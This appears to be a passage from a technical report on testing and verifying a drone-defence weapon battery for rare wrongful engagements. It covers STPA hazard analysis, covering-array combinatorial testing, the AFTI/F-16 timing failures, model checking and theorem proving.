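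| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A gun keeps firing after a friendly aircraft enters its line of fire |

The analysts do not need to know whether any of this can happen in the real battery until the last step, when they find out by tracing what could cause each unsafe command.

The controller would fire on a friendly drone only if the drone had neither a valid radio reply nor a match on the flight list, so the analysts look for ways it could lack both. They already know that radio replies go missing. To see how a match could fail, they check where each height comes from and what it is measured against, and find that the two specifications use different references for height.

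The remedy is to include the reference in every message that contains a height, and to make the controller convert heights to a common reference before comparing them. Testers can then fly a friendly drone over the plateau with its radio replies switched off and the battery's weapons locked, and check that the controller holds fire. Because they know what to look for, they can stage this combination in one encounter, whereas trials that sampled real conditions would need about 6,000 encounters for a 95 per cent chance of including it.

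In a different scenario, the controller could fire after the operator has stopped the engagement. Suppose the stop command applies to a track number. The friendly drone banks, and the radar loses it for three seconds, then finds it again and gives it a new number, as its specification requires. The stop still applies only to the old number, so the controller treats the drone as a new target and fires. The display shows the engagement as stopped, so the operator has no reason to act again.

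Designers could extend the stop to any new track that appears near where a stopped track vanished, and make the display warn the operator. To test the change, engineers could insert gaps of different lengths into the radar data just after an operator presses stop. They should use several operators, because the outcome depends partly on how quickly a person notices the new track.

### The missile-defence analysis

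One of the earliest real weapons analysed with STPA was the US Ballistic Missile Defense System, which combines radars, ships, command centres and interceptor missiles. Many of these had begun as separate programmes, each with its own safety work. The Missile Defense Agency wanted to know what new risks arose from connecting them, especially whether the system could launch an interceptor by mistake.

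Pereira and colleagues describe the method using a fictional interceptor system. Their worked example is "fire enable", a command that tells a launch station to start accepting orders for live missiles. If the command never arrives, no missile launches, so the analysts set that case aside as a matter of military effectiveness. If it arrives when it should not, it removes one barrier to an accidental launch. The command cannot stop too soon, because it is a single message.

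The analysts then looked for reasons why the command might be sent wrongly. According to the specification, the fire-control computer sends it when an operator declares weapons free and the system has at least one "active" track. The specification did not clearly define "active". The analysts learned from interviews with the developers that operators choose the rules for declaring a track inactive and could switch them all off. Every old track would then stay active, and an accidental weapons-free command would enable firing with no threat in the sky.

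In another scenario, the crew tests the system with a simulated interceptor. The launch station reports whether it is connected to simulators or live missiles, but the report takes a moment to arrive. In that time, the computer could send a test command to a station with live missiles. Leveson's nuclear-war essay describes another case, in which the computer enables firing, then identifies the target as friendly and sends a command to disable it. The two commands travel by different channels, so a delay could make them arrive in the wrong order and leave the launch station enabled.

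In the simulator scenario, the operators and software work as intended, and in the other two no component needs to fail. These scenarios support the claim that STPA can find interaction faults, but the evidence for its effect on the real programme is weaker. Leveson reported in 2019 slides that two people, neither familiar with the system at the start, spent five months on the analysis and found so many paths to an accidental launch that the agency delayed deployment by six months. Pereira and colleagues do not give the number of findings or mention a delay. They say only that managers used the results to decide which risks to accept and to plan remedies for the rest.

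The choice of hazard also limits what an analysis covers. The team in this example was looking for accidental launches, so its analysis would not have covered a fault that stopped an interceptor from launching against a real attack.

### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson's slides summarise several cases in which analysts applied STPA and older methods to the same system.

| System | Older methods | STPA |
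|---|---|---|
| Medical device later recalled | Over 70 causes of accidents, found by a team of experts in months or years | Over 175 causes, found by one "semi-expert" in weeks or a month |
| Nuclear power plant | Four methods, all of which missed an accident that had really happened | Found the accident, which the analysts had not known about |
| Warning system of the Army's UH-60MU helicopter | A separate analysis using standard civil and military procedures | Found the same causes, plus design flaws, human behaviour and interactions |
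| Range extender for electric cars | Three times the effort, with fewer findings | More findings |

A longer list of causes isn't necessarily better, because it may include dangers that could never arise or count one danger several times. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson describes how NASA identified about 100 risks in a planned reorganisation of its safety work, while an independent MIT team using her approach found about 250, including all of NASA's. She notes that NASA may have considered some of the extra risks and discarded them.

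The nuclear plant comparison, which took two graduate students two weeks, is more convincing because it had a real accident to check against, though only one. In a US Navy case, STPA came close to predicting an accident. Two escort vessels with automatic positioning systems had collided twice during tests. STPA found scenarios that fault trees and FMEA had missed, but an admiral rejected the findings because the older approach had worked for 40 years. According to Leveson, a vessel ran into a submarine within two months of entering service, in one of the ways the analysts had described.

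All these accounts come from the inventor of STPA, who also states that every study to measure effort found that STPA took orders of magnitude less. The results of at least one experiment contradict this. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply STPA, fault trees and FMEA to three systems. STPA covered a wider range of software safety requirements but took inexperienced analysts longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that STPA finds interactions that older methods miss, but whether it saves time is much less certain.

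### Military use and guidance

The best-documented recent military case concerns the XQ-58A, an uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force first flew under the control of machine-learning agents in July 2023. Separate programmes had developed the aircraft and the agents, which had learned to fly in simulation. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes three working sessions of four, five and two days, the first two of which included training. The team assumed that the agents could do anything at any time, rather than trying to predict their behaviour, and examined whether the aircraft's protections and the people supervising the flight could cope.

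The protections had gaps. The aircraft limited the size of each command from an agent, but did not block dangerous combinations of commands that were each within limits. It also did not keep track of earlier commands, so an agent could make the aircraft swing back and forth more and more violently. Another mechanism switched the agent off if the aircraft left a permitted range of height and speed. The team could not easily change that range, so the only way to test the mechanism was to fly up to the real limits. The remote pilot's display could also show "autonomy mode" when the agent was not in control.

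The Department of Defense guidebook recommends STPA for planning tests of autonomous systems and uses this aircraft as its case study. The analysis came after the required airworthiness and safety reviews, yet it uncovered 50 more safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Most of the changes had to be procedural because the design was already fixed. Bowers and Thomas call some of them "band-aids" and advise starting the analysis during design. They recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis, with testers, operators and system specialists attending in person.

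According to the guidebook, STPA is valuable because it covers people, software and organisations together, and can reveal flawed designs as well as failed components. The guidebook also describes two limitations. The quality of results may vary widely with the analysts' skill and the involvement of experts, and the method does not directly produce a probability or severity for each risk.

Defence programmes also use STPA beyond aircraft. *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, a lecture by Leveson, lists the Air Force's new land-based nuclear missile and the Army's next generation of helicopters among the programmes using it. Slides by Crombie (2025) describe how the Aerospace Corporation, a research centre that supports US space programmes, applied STPA to software that uses two language-processing models to spot problems affecting several customers, such as shortages of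 supplies at launch bases. That use shows that the method is flexible but provides little evidence about weapons.

The main US military standard for this work is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). It calls for eliminating hazards where possible and reducing the risk from those that remain. It includes tasks for analysing a system's functions and for analysing several systems working together, so it covers more than broken parts. Leveson says STPA satisfies the standard, but a programme can also meet it with fault trees and FMEA, as the Navy did with its escort vessels.

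The standard may change. DeLuca (2024) reports that a review group had identified 62 gaps in it, and that the Air Force would publish a revision in stages if the group recommended one and officials approved. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) finds that the standard gives little guidance on which remedies suit which level of risk, so the battery's designers could find the height fault and still not know how much protection against it is enough. The paper proposes borrowing from a safety standard for road vehicles.

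### Whether analysis can replace exhaustive testing

Analysts using STPA do not have to list every state of a system. If the battery has 12 commands, they consider 48 entries instead of billions of combinations of conditions. Pereira and colleagues count it as an advantage that the work ends once the analysts have examined every command.

Reaching that end point doesn't guarantee that the analysis is complete. The analysts can examine every command in their diagram and still miss one that the diagram leaves out, or an influence that isn't a command, such as the oil that leaked through Perrow's tanker. Even with a correct diagram, the list of causes has no definite end. Any competent team would list "the controller fires on a friendly drone", but it would find the height fault only if somebody thought to check what the heights were measured against.

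A more formal version of STPA, which Leveson's lecture credits to her colleague John Thomas, helps with part of the problem. The analysts describe each situation by a set of variables and record whether giving a command there would cause a hazard, and whether withholding it would. A computer can then check that no situation makes both choices hazardous. In symbols, for every command *a*, every situation *c* and any two hazards *h*₁ and *h*₂, the following must never be true:

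HP(*h*₁, *a*, *c*) and HNP(*h*₂, *a*, *c*)

Here HP means that providing the command causes the hazard, and HNP means that not providing it does.

Suppose the analysts describe situations only by what the controller can detect, and count a choice as hazardous if it could lead to harm. An aircraft that sends no reply, matches no listed flight and is approaching fast then fails the check, because firing might kill a friendly crew and holding fire might lose the site. No firing rule can fix this, so the designers need to give the controller better information or more time. But ten variables with three values each make 59,049 situations, and the analysis will cover the height reference only if an analyst has included it as a variable.

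Leveson writes in her essay that engineers now build systems whose harmful behaviour they cannot fully anticipate before use. The best defence of her approach is that they often don't need to, because one well-chosen constraint can block many causes at once. For example, the battery could hold fire on any track that has given a valid friendly reply within the past minute. This rule would usually protect the drone on the plateau, whether heights, a wrong clock or a lost message caused the flight list mismatch. Analysts would have to examine the rule too, because it would create a new interaction. If the radar confused two aircraft whose paths crossed, an attacker could inherit the friendly drone's protection.

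Leveson also rejects the complaint that STPA gives no probability of failure. In her view, such probabilities make sense only for random events, and neither software nor people fail at random. But the conditions that trigger a software fault occur with some frequency, even if the software responds to them the same way each time. The battery's requirement is a rate, and an analysis that removes some causes does not show how often the remaining ones occur.

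An analysis can still reduce the number of trials needed. Without one, testers who were 50 per cent sure that the battery had no fault like the height fault needed roughly 6,500 clean trials to become 95 per cent sure. If an analysis that catches four out of five such faults finds none, the testers can start out 83 per cent sure and need only about 3,000 clean trials, which is still about 50 times as many as their budget allows. To reach 95 per cent without any trials, they would need an analysis that catches about 19 out of 20 such faults.

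The published comparisons cannot show whether STPA is that good, because they count the dangers each method found, but the total number of dangers is unknown. Researchers could get a better estimate by planting known faults in a design and giving it to analysts who do not know where the faults are.

Learned components make the last step of STPA harder. An engineer can read the controller's rules to see why it might fire on a friend, but the image classifier has no such rules. Leveson concluded in 2019 that AI could not be made trustworthy enough for nuclear command systems, even with the new methods. Bowers and Thomas avoided the difficulty by assuming the worst about the agents and analysing everything around them. That was reasonable for a test flight, in which a remote pilot could switch the agent off and take over. But if the battery's designers assume that the classifier may give any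 label at any time, they cannot let the controller use the labels to decide whether to fire, and the camera loses most of its value. To use the labels, they need evidence of how often the classifier is wrong and under what conditions, which STPA cannot provide.

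## Choosing combinations of conditions to test

Hazard analysis gives testers a list of conditions worth staging, but they must still choose how to combine them in a limited number of trials. Combinatorial testing is one way to choose. Testers list the conditions they can vary, called factors, with a few values for each. A computer program then picks a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two factors, or for any three or more.

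### How a covering array works

If three conditions of the drone-defence battery are each either present or absent, testing every combination would take eight tests, but four are enough to include every combination of any two conditions.

| Test | High ground | Reply missing | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

For any two columns, the tests include all four possibilities: neither condition, each one alone, and both. Engineers call such a table a covering array. A test set has t-way coverage if every combination of values of any t factors appears in at least one test, so this one has two-way, or pairwise, coverage. It lacks three-way coverage. For example, no test combines high ground, a missing reply and rain.

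The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a control panel with 34 on-off switches. The panel has about 17 billion possible settings, yet 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 tests do so for any four. So few are enough because each test sets all 34 switches and therefore covers one combination for each of the 5,984 ways to choose three of them. Covering every six-way combination takes 522 tests, according to NIST's *Lockheed Martin Study*.

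For n factors with v values each, the number of tests is roughly proportional to

v^t × log n

Extra factors add few tests, but raising t, the number of factors tested in combination, by one multiplies the number of tests by about v, the number of values per factor. Kuhn and colleagues advise testers to use fewer than about ten values per factor.

Random tests cover many combinations too. For ten factors with four values each, NIST's test-generating program, ACTS, covered every three-way combination in 151 tests. The same number of random tests covered 90 per cent of the combinations, but full coverage took 914 random tests. A covering array therefore helps mainly by covering the last tenth of the combinations with far fewer tests. Kuhn (2016), in *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*, reports a similarly modest difference for a network simulator. A set of 752 tests with four-way coverage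 exposed 14 configurations that could freeze the network, while random sets of the same size exposed between 10 and 13 on average.

### How many conditions real failures need

Testing every three-way or four-way combination of conditions is most useful if few failures require more conditions than that. NIST researchers began studying how many conditions failures require in 1999 and found that nobody had measured this beyond two conditions. They read failure reports and counted the conditions that had to hold for each failure to occur. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) brought the early results together in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*.

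The medical data came from 15 years of US recalls, the browser and server data from early versions of Mozilla and Apache, and the NASA data from 329 error reports on a scientific database still in development. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions. It also includes two later sets of figures from the NIST guide.

| Software | One condition | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Up to five | Up to six |
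|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (planted faults) | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

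No failure in these studies needed more than six conditions to trigger it. The most complex medical failure needed four. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) lists them: a pump had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged.

One or two factors trigger most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. If every failure in a system needs at most t conditions, testing all t-way combinations is in principle as good as testing every combination. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes four-way to six-way coverage as "effectively exhaustive", with the qualification "within reason", and acknowledges that such coverage cannot guarantee finding every defect.

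The rule matters for rare interactions because a failure can need few conditions and still be very rare. The height fault causes a failure only once in 2,000 encounters, but it needs three conditions: high ground, a friendly drone and a missing reply. A three-way covering array includes these three together as reliably as it includes any common combination of three.

NIST checked the rule on software that it had already tested exhaustively. Its 36,626 tests of how browsers handle events, such as mouse clicks, covered every combination of the chosen values. According to Kuhn's talk, the two-way and three-way sets each exposed 27 of the 72 failures, and a four-way set of 1,818 tests exposed all of them.

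Kuhn and colleagues suggest raising t until the tests find no new failures, and then, optionally, raising it once more. Testers who skipped the optional step here would have missed 45 of the 72 failures.

The structure of programs may partly explain the rule. Of 7,685 decision points from avionics software, 74 per cent depended on a single variable and 98 per cent on three or fewer, though one depended on 19. Failures generally depended on more conditions than individual decisions did, perhaps because a program often has to pass through several decision points before it reaches the faulty code.

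### Twelve factors for the battery

The battery's testers might choose 12 factors with four values each.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Height of site above sea level | 20, 60, 120 or 600 metres |
| Approaching aircraft | Small attack drone, large attack drone, civilian light aircraft, friendly drone |
| Coded radio reply | After one query, two queries, three queries, or never |
| Speed | Slow, moderate, fast, very fast |
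| Height of aircraft above ground | 50, 150, 500 or 1,500 metres |
| Weather | Clear, haze, rain, snow |
| Light | Day, low sun, dusk, night |
| Other aircraft in view | 0, 1, 5 or 20 |
| Flights on the friendly list | 1, 5, 20 or 100 |
| Radar jamming | None, weak, moderate, strong |
| Time since start-up | Ten minutes, an hour, a day, a week |
| Operator's other tasks | None, one, two, three |

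Twelve factors with four values each give 4^12, or about 16.8 million, combinations. At ten trials a day, testing them all would take about 4,600 years. The next table compares full coverage with partial coverage. It uses ACTS's results for 10 and 15 factors because NIST's guide does not list 12.

| Coverage | Combinations to cover | Lower limit on tests | Tests from ACTS, 10 to 15 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
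| Two-way | 1,056 | 16 | 30 to 33 |
| Three-way | 14,080 | 64 | 151 to 179 |
| Four-way | 126,720 | 256 | 657 to 940 |

Any three of the factors have 64 combinations of values, and each test can include only one of them, so three-way coverage needs at least 64 tests and cannot fit into the 60 live trials. The mathematician Charles Colbourn gives the general minimum as v^t, where v is the number of values per factor and t is the number of factors in each combination. The smallest possible array is often larger than this, and its exact size is usually unknown. Grömping notes in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* that the ready-made arrays in NIST's library are sometimes substantially larger than the best known.

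Two-way coverage fits within the 60 trials, with some to spare. If the testers kept only two values per factor, they should also have enough trials for four-way coverage of the battery's 12 factors, since ACTS achieved it in 42 tests for 10 factors and 58 for 15. The choice of values would then be critical. Site heights of 20 and 600 metres would expose the height fault, but 20 and 120 metres would not, because the controller tolerates differences of up to 150 metres.

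Even incomplete coverage is much better than waiting for conditions to arise. If the testers chose 60 of the 16.8 million combinations at random, they would have about a 61 per cent chance of including a friendly drone that sends no reply at the 600-metre site, compared with 3 per cent for 60 trials that followed the frequencies of real use. However, the randomly chosen trials do not resemble real use, so the testers cannot use the zero-failure formula to calculate a failure rate from a clean result.

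Some combinations cannot occur. A civilian light aircraft, for instance, does not carry the equipment that sends the coded reply. Testers should not simply delete a test that contains such a combination, because it may be the only test that covers some other combination. ACTS accepts a list of impossible combinations and generates tests that avoid them.

Much of the remaining work can move to a laboratory, where engineers would connect the battery's real computers to simulated radar, camera and radio signals. If each encounter lasts one minute, 940 tests with four-way coverage take about 16 hours. Live trials can then cover the pairs and concentrate on whatever is hard to simulate, such as a wing blocking an aerial or a tired operator. In the simulation, the engineers would have to calculate the radar's height and the listed height from separate numbers. If both came from the same number,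 they would always agree and the height fault would never appear in the tests.

Evaluators can measure the coverage of a completed test programme even if its designers never used a covering array. Kuhn and colleagues measured a set of tests with 94 factors and found that it included every combination of values for about 95 per cent of the pairs of factors. Testers can also use such a measurement to find missing combinations and add them. NIST's bibliography *Papers* includes later work that extends combinatorial measures to machine learning.

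### Use on defence software

Combinatorial testing grew out of the design of experiments, a branch of statistics in which researchers vary several factors together according to a plan. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues write in *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (2016) that the Department of Defense endorses designed experiments, and that an Air Force test group at Eglin Air Force Base was among the first to use combinatorial testing extensively on software and systems.

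A traditional designed experiment has few factors and measures a quantity, such as how far away the radar detects a drone in different weather. A balanced design, in which each combination occurs equally often, lets statisticians estimate how much each factor raises or lowers the result. Software tests usually have many factors and either pass or fail. Kuhn explains that interactions in software change the path a program takes, so a covering array needs to include each combination only once. The battery's testers need designed experiments to measure its performance and covering arrays to look for wrongful engagements.

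Lockheed Martin, the US defence contractor, tried combinatorial testing in eight pilot projects, including an electronic warfare system and a study of aircraft engine failures. It estimated that the method could cut the cost of planning and designing tests by up to 20 per cent if a programme adopted it early, and could increase test coverage by 20 to 50 per cent. *Introducing Combinatorial Testing in a Large Organization*, by Hagar, Kuhn and colleagues, also reports that results varied between projects. Kuhn's talk gives the saving as 20 per cent of test costs, which is a larger claim because planning and design are only part of the cost of testing. The estimate does not include how many dangerous faults the method found.

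Another pilot project re-examined why the fins under the F-16 fighter had been failing, a problem Lockheed's engineers had already solved through many months of wind-tunnel tests and expert analysis. The later team varied altitude, speed, manoeuvre and type of aircraft, and concluded that combinatorial tests could have reproduced the original programme without the expert.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the team already knew the answer. The harmful interactions involved speeds of Mach 0.95 and 0.97, together with sideslips and rolls. Kuhn's summary lists test speeds only at intervals of Mach 0.1, which include neither speed. NIST's *Industrial Case Studies* describes a series of iterations, and the team would have needed some of them to reach those two speeds.

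The same collection includes a Marine Corps project that used the method to check equipment against the standard for Link 16, a military data link, and reported a measurable increase in coverage. In a trial on avionics software with 196,000 lines of code, engineers generated 47,040 tests in 75 seconds, then ran and analysed them in 2.6 hours. The tests caught every defect the engineers had planted. The trial is good evidence that running thousands of tests is practical, but planted defects may be easier to find than those nobody anticipated.

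Comparisons on civilian software give clearer counts of real faults. Students at the University of Texas at Dallas retested four software packages from a project that Kuhn describes as a subway control system. The company had found seven bugs with 438 tests. The students found 22 with 296 combinatorial tests, in a quarter of the time, but missed one of the company's seven.

*Combinatorial Software Testing* describes ten commercial projects in which teams using pairwise tests found 2.4 times as many defects per hour as teams that chose tests by hand, but only 13 per cent more in total. For a weapon, the number of defects found matters more than how quickly they are found. Justin Hunter, who ran the comparison and co-wrote the article, founded a company that sells a combinatorial testing tool.

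### Faults that covering arrays can miss

The interaction rule comes from faults that investigators have already found and explained. A failure that needs ten conditions would probably occur very rarely, and investigators might never identify all ten. Among the medical recalls, only 109 of 342 reports contained enough detail to count the conditions.

The NIST researchers accept much of this objection. They call their results inconclusive, and the 2004 study states that testers can never know in advance how many conditions are needed to trigger every fault. The 2010 guide adds that testing and use may remove the simple faults first, leaving ones that need more conditions. The evidence on this is mixed, since the 2004 study found no clear difference between products in use and products in development. The researchers' main defence is NIST's report that it has never seen a failure involving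 more than six factors.

That record may not carry over to autonomous weapons, and the table of failures includes none. The closest example in the 2004 study is probably the Remote Agent, NASA software that planned a spacecraft's operations without human intervention. Testing all pairs of inputs found over 80 per cent of two classes of bugs in its planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

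A covering array also includes only the factors that testers list. If the battery's testers left out the height of the site and held every trial on the coast, they could run all 4.2 million combinations of the other 11 factors without finding the height fault. The NIST researchers point out that extra factors add few tests. For three-way coverage of factors with four values each, ACTS needed 179 tests for 15 factors and 233 for 25. Laboratory testers can therefore include conditions that seem irrelevant, but on a range each new factor may require another site, aircraft or jammer. Testers also cannot list a condition that nobody has thought of, so hazard analysis should come first.

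Testers must also reduce continuous quantities to a few values. Kuhn and colleagues recommend dividing a range wherever the specification implies a change in behaviour, then testing at each boundary and just to either side. For example, a cash machine with a limit of $300 needs a test at exactly $300, because a programmer may have written "less than 300" by mistake. This advice would not help testers find the height fault, which appears when a site is more than 150 metres above sea level. No specification mentions that boundary, because it exists only because of the mismatch.

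NIST also recommends measuring branch coverage, the share of the possible outcomes of a program's decisions that the tests have exercised. Low coverage suggests that the testers chose poor values. But trials on the coast can exercise both outcomes of the controller's height comparison, because friendly drones match the flight list and attackers do not. Branch coverage would then be complete even though the fault remained.

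Thousands of tests are of little use without a test oracle, which is a way to determine whether each result is correct. Kuhn and colleagues describe several kinds. The easiest is to watch for crashes, but this would miss a battery that fires on the wrong aircraft while its software keeps running. A mathematical model can calculate the correct result for each test, but it takes a lot of work to build. An option requiring an intermediate amount of work is to write assertions into the program, which automatically check conditions that should always hold. In tests of smart cards, assertions caught 80 to 90 per cent of errors.

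Assertions could make the height fault much easier to find. For example, the engineers could add a check that every friendly drone in a trial matches an entry on the flight list. At the 600-metre site, this check would fail even when the drone's radio reply arrives and the controller correctly holds fire. High ground and a friendly drone would then be enough to reveal the fault. Pairwise coverage includes that pair and fits into the 60 live trials, so it would be certain to expose the fault.

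Testing a combination once may still not trigger the failure. The drone's reply may arrive before the controller decides whether to fire. Strong jamming may prevent the radar from forming a track, and the trial would still count towards 220 three-way combinations that the controller never processed. If a combination causes a failure one time in five, a single trial has an 80 per cent chance of missing it. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo accept that their approach may be less effective for real-time software and software that depends on sequences of events. NIST has since developed arrays that cover different orders of events, but the battery's decision can also depend on how many seconds separate them.

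## Interactions of order and timing, and when proof can replace testing

A covering array fixes the conditions of each trial, but not the order in which the battery's programs act on them. The radar software, the data link and the engagement controller run at the same time and send one another messages. The programs can therefore act in a different order in two trials under identical conditions, and perhaps only one of those trials ends in a wrongful engagement.

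Suppose two programs each carry out ten steps. Each keeps its own steps in order, but the steps of one can fall anywhere among the steps of the other. The number of possible orders is the number of ways to choose which ten of the 20 positions belong to the first program:

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

A third program with ten steps raises the number of possible orders to 30!/(10!)³, or about 5.55 trillion. At a thousand tests a second, trying every order would take about three minutes for two programs and 176 years for three. Most orders give the same result, because most steps do not touch anything that another program uses. But testers who see only the battery's behaviour cannot tell which orders matter.

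A program's behavior can also depend on earlier events. If ten kinds of event are possible, there are a million different sequences of six events. The testers' covering array includes the time since start-up, but two batteries that have run for a week may have tracked different aircraft.

Failures that depend on timing are also hard to reproduce. Suppose a message causes a wrongful engagement only if it arrives during one particular millisecond of each second. If the testers see the failure once and repeat the trial 100 times, they have a 90 per cent chance of not seeing it again, and they may blame a loose cable. Adding code to record each message may not help, because running that code changes the timing and can make the failure disappear.

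### The AFTI/F-16 research aircraft

In the 1980s, NASA, the US Air Force and the US Navy tested an experimental fighter called the AFTI/F-16. *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (Mackall, 1988) describes how three computers controlled the aircraft together. Each calculated commands for the control surfaces and compared its results with the others'. If one computer's results differed too much, the system treated it as failed and continued with the other two. A simpler analogue system served as a backup.

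The three computers did not share a clock, because the contractor believed that lightning or electromagnetic interference could disrupt any synchronising mechanism and so disable all three at once. Each computer therefore read the sensors at a slightly different moment.

On flight 44, three conditions coincided. The aircraft was in one of several particular control modes, the pilot was pressing a rudder pedal fully at 170 knots, and the computers' airspeed values differed by 3 knots because of sensor noise and the timing differences.

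The software faded out pedal commands below 170 knots to keep the aircraft controllable, so each computer let through a different amount of the same command. Each then used that amount as the starting value of a running total. The computers' commands to the canards, a pair of extra control surfaces, drifted apart until each computer classified the other two as failed.

The analogue backup should have taken over, but the designers had assumed that two computers would never fail at the same moment, and the software did not switch to it. The pilot could not reset the system and landed using a single computer, although no hardware had failed.

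Engineers had tested those control modes on the ground for months, and the pedal fade-out many times. But they had not controlled or measured the noise and the timing differences, and the airspeeds had never differed enough. A covering array of modes, speeds and pedal positions would probably have missed the failure too. The software met its specification because the specification covered component failures but not false reports of failure. Three false alarms on earlier flights had pointed to the danger, and the programme had accepted the risk.

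Repairs were hard to test for the same reason. Each computer chose between two calculations, and another false alarm arose when one chose differently from the others. The engineers made the computers vote on the choice, and the new software passed extensive simulation. When a pilot repeated the manoeuvre, the alarm came back. The computers had voted, but each had then used its own original choice. The simulation had not exposed this mistake because it did not include sensor noise.

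In 175 hours of flight, the system detected one real fault, a displaced pin in the wiring, and reported 15 false ones caused by its design. On the ground, its self-test failed many times. The engineers suspected electromagnetic interference but never confirmed it. *Design for Validation* attributes most of the in-flight anomalies to oversights in joining systems that separate teams had developed. Mackall concluded that conventional testing of all the necessary conditions would take a decade, and called the design "untestable" because nobody could try every possible timing of the three computers.

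*Formal Specification and Verification of a Fault-Masking and Transient-Recovery Model* (Rushby, 1991) explains why tolerating larger disagreements was a poor solution. The AFTI/F-16 allowed its computers' outputs to differ by 15 per cent plus an allowance for how fast the value was changing. Wide limits reduce false alarms but hide real faults. On the X-29A, another research aircraft, a nose sensor that wrongly read zero at low speed would have stayed within the limits and made the aircraft unstable. The aircraft made 162 flights before a simulation revealed the problem.

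Rushby favours synchronised computers that exchange their sensor readings before calculating. Working computers then produce identical results, so any difference reveals a fault. This design eliminates most of the possible orders of events, so the designers no longer have to test them. It requires extra hardware because a faulty computer may send different times to different partners. Keeping the clocks synchronised despite one such computer takes four computers in total.

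### Model checking: trying every order in a model

In any system whose parts run at the same time, some events can still occur in more than one order. In model checking, an engineer writes a simplified description of the system, and a program explores every state the description allows.

Suppose the battery's engagement controller consists of two programs on separate processors. The decision program sends the message "authorised" when it chooses a target, and "cancelled" if the operator then presses stop. The firing program is idle until it receives "authorised", then becomes ready to fire. If it receives "cancelled" while it is ready, it becomes idle again. The messages travel by different routes, so either can arrive first.

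The engineer needs three variables. Each message is unsent, on its way or delivered, and the firing program is idle, ready or finished firing, which makes 27 combinations. The engineer also specifies that the firing program must never be ready after "cancelled" has arrived.

The checker starts with both messages unsent and the firing program idle. It lists every state reachable in one step, then every state one step beyond those, and stops when it finds no new ones. It finds 11 states, one of which violates the property, and prints the steps that lead to that state.

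| Step | Event | Firing program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The decision program sends "authorised" | Idle |
| 2 | The operator presses stop, and the decision program sends "cancelled" | Idle |
| 3 | "Cancelled" arrives first | Idle, with nothing to cancel |
| 4 | "Authorised" arrives | Ready to fire |

The checker does not use probabilities, so it finds this crossing equally easily whether it happens every day or once in a billion engagements.

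The engineers could make the firing program remember a cancellation and ignore any later authorisation. All ten reachable states of the new model satisfy the property. But after one cancellation the battery would never fire again, so the engineers must number the engagements and apply each cancellation to only one of them. If ten engagements can be in progress at once, each with ten possible states, the model has up to ten billion states. Model checkers can skip many states that make no difference, but they still run out of memory or time on large models.

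The method is practical for parts of real avionics. Cofer, Whalen and Miller report a project in which engineers expressed the software requirements as 593 properties and found 98 errors in early designs. By the end, the product's own engineers were rerunning the checks after every design change. For an Air Force project on uncrewed aircraft, the same researchers analysed software that votes among three copies of each sensor reading, a function similar to the one that caused trouble on the AFTI/F-16.

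### Theorem proving: covering any number of engagements

In theorem proving, someone writes a logical argument, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step. The argument can cover infinitely many cases.

Suppose the firing program keeps two lists of engagement numbers, R for those ready to fire and B for those cancelled. It follows three rules:

- When "authorised" arrives for an engagement, add its number to R, unless the number is in B.
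- When "cancelled" arrives, add the number to B and remove it from R.
- Fire only on an engagement in R, and then remove its number from R.

The engineers want to prove that no number is ever in both lists, or in symbols

R ∩ B = ∅

Both lists are empty at the start, so the statement is true then. The authorisation rule adds a number to R only if it is not in B. The cancellation rule adds a number to B and removes it from R. The firing rule only removes numbers from R. So if the statement is true before any step, it is true afterwards, and it remains true after any number of steps. No number ever leaves B, so the program cannot fire on an engagement after receiving its cancellation. This holds for any number of engagements and any order of messages, which no amount of testing could show.

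The proof covers every behaviour of the model, but it applies to the real battery only if the model's assumptions are true. One assumption is that each rule runs without interruption. In the real software, one routine might find a number in R and then fire after another has processed that number's cancellation. Another assumption is that B keeps its contents. If the processor restarts with an empty list, a delayed authorisation can get through. The model also sets no limit on how long a cancellation takes to arrive.

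Rushby's own machine-checked proof has such limits. It shows that voting among redundant computers hides the faults of a minority, but it assumes that the computers are perfectly synchronised and that each vote is a single indivisible step. Rushby notes that real computers are synchronised only approximately. The proof also doesn't cover design faults in the flight software, which would affect every copy at once.

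### Verified software in military vehicles

Proofs about real code used to take a huge amount of work. Slides from the research institute SRI (1994) report 315,000 hours for 9,000 lines of SACEM, a French train-control program, or 35 hours a line. They recommend saving proof for the parts that other methods handle badly, such as timing and fault tolerance.

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, put the original effort at about 20 person-years. The proofs are roughly 200,000 lines long for 8,700 lines of C code, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

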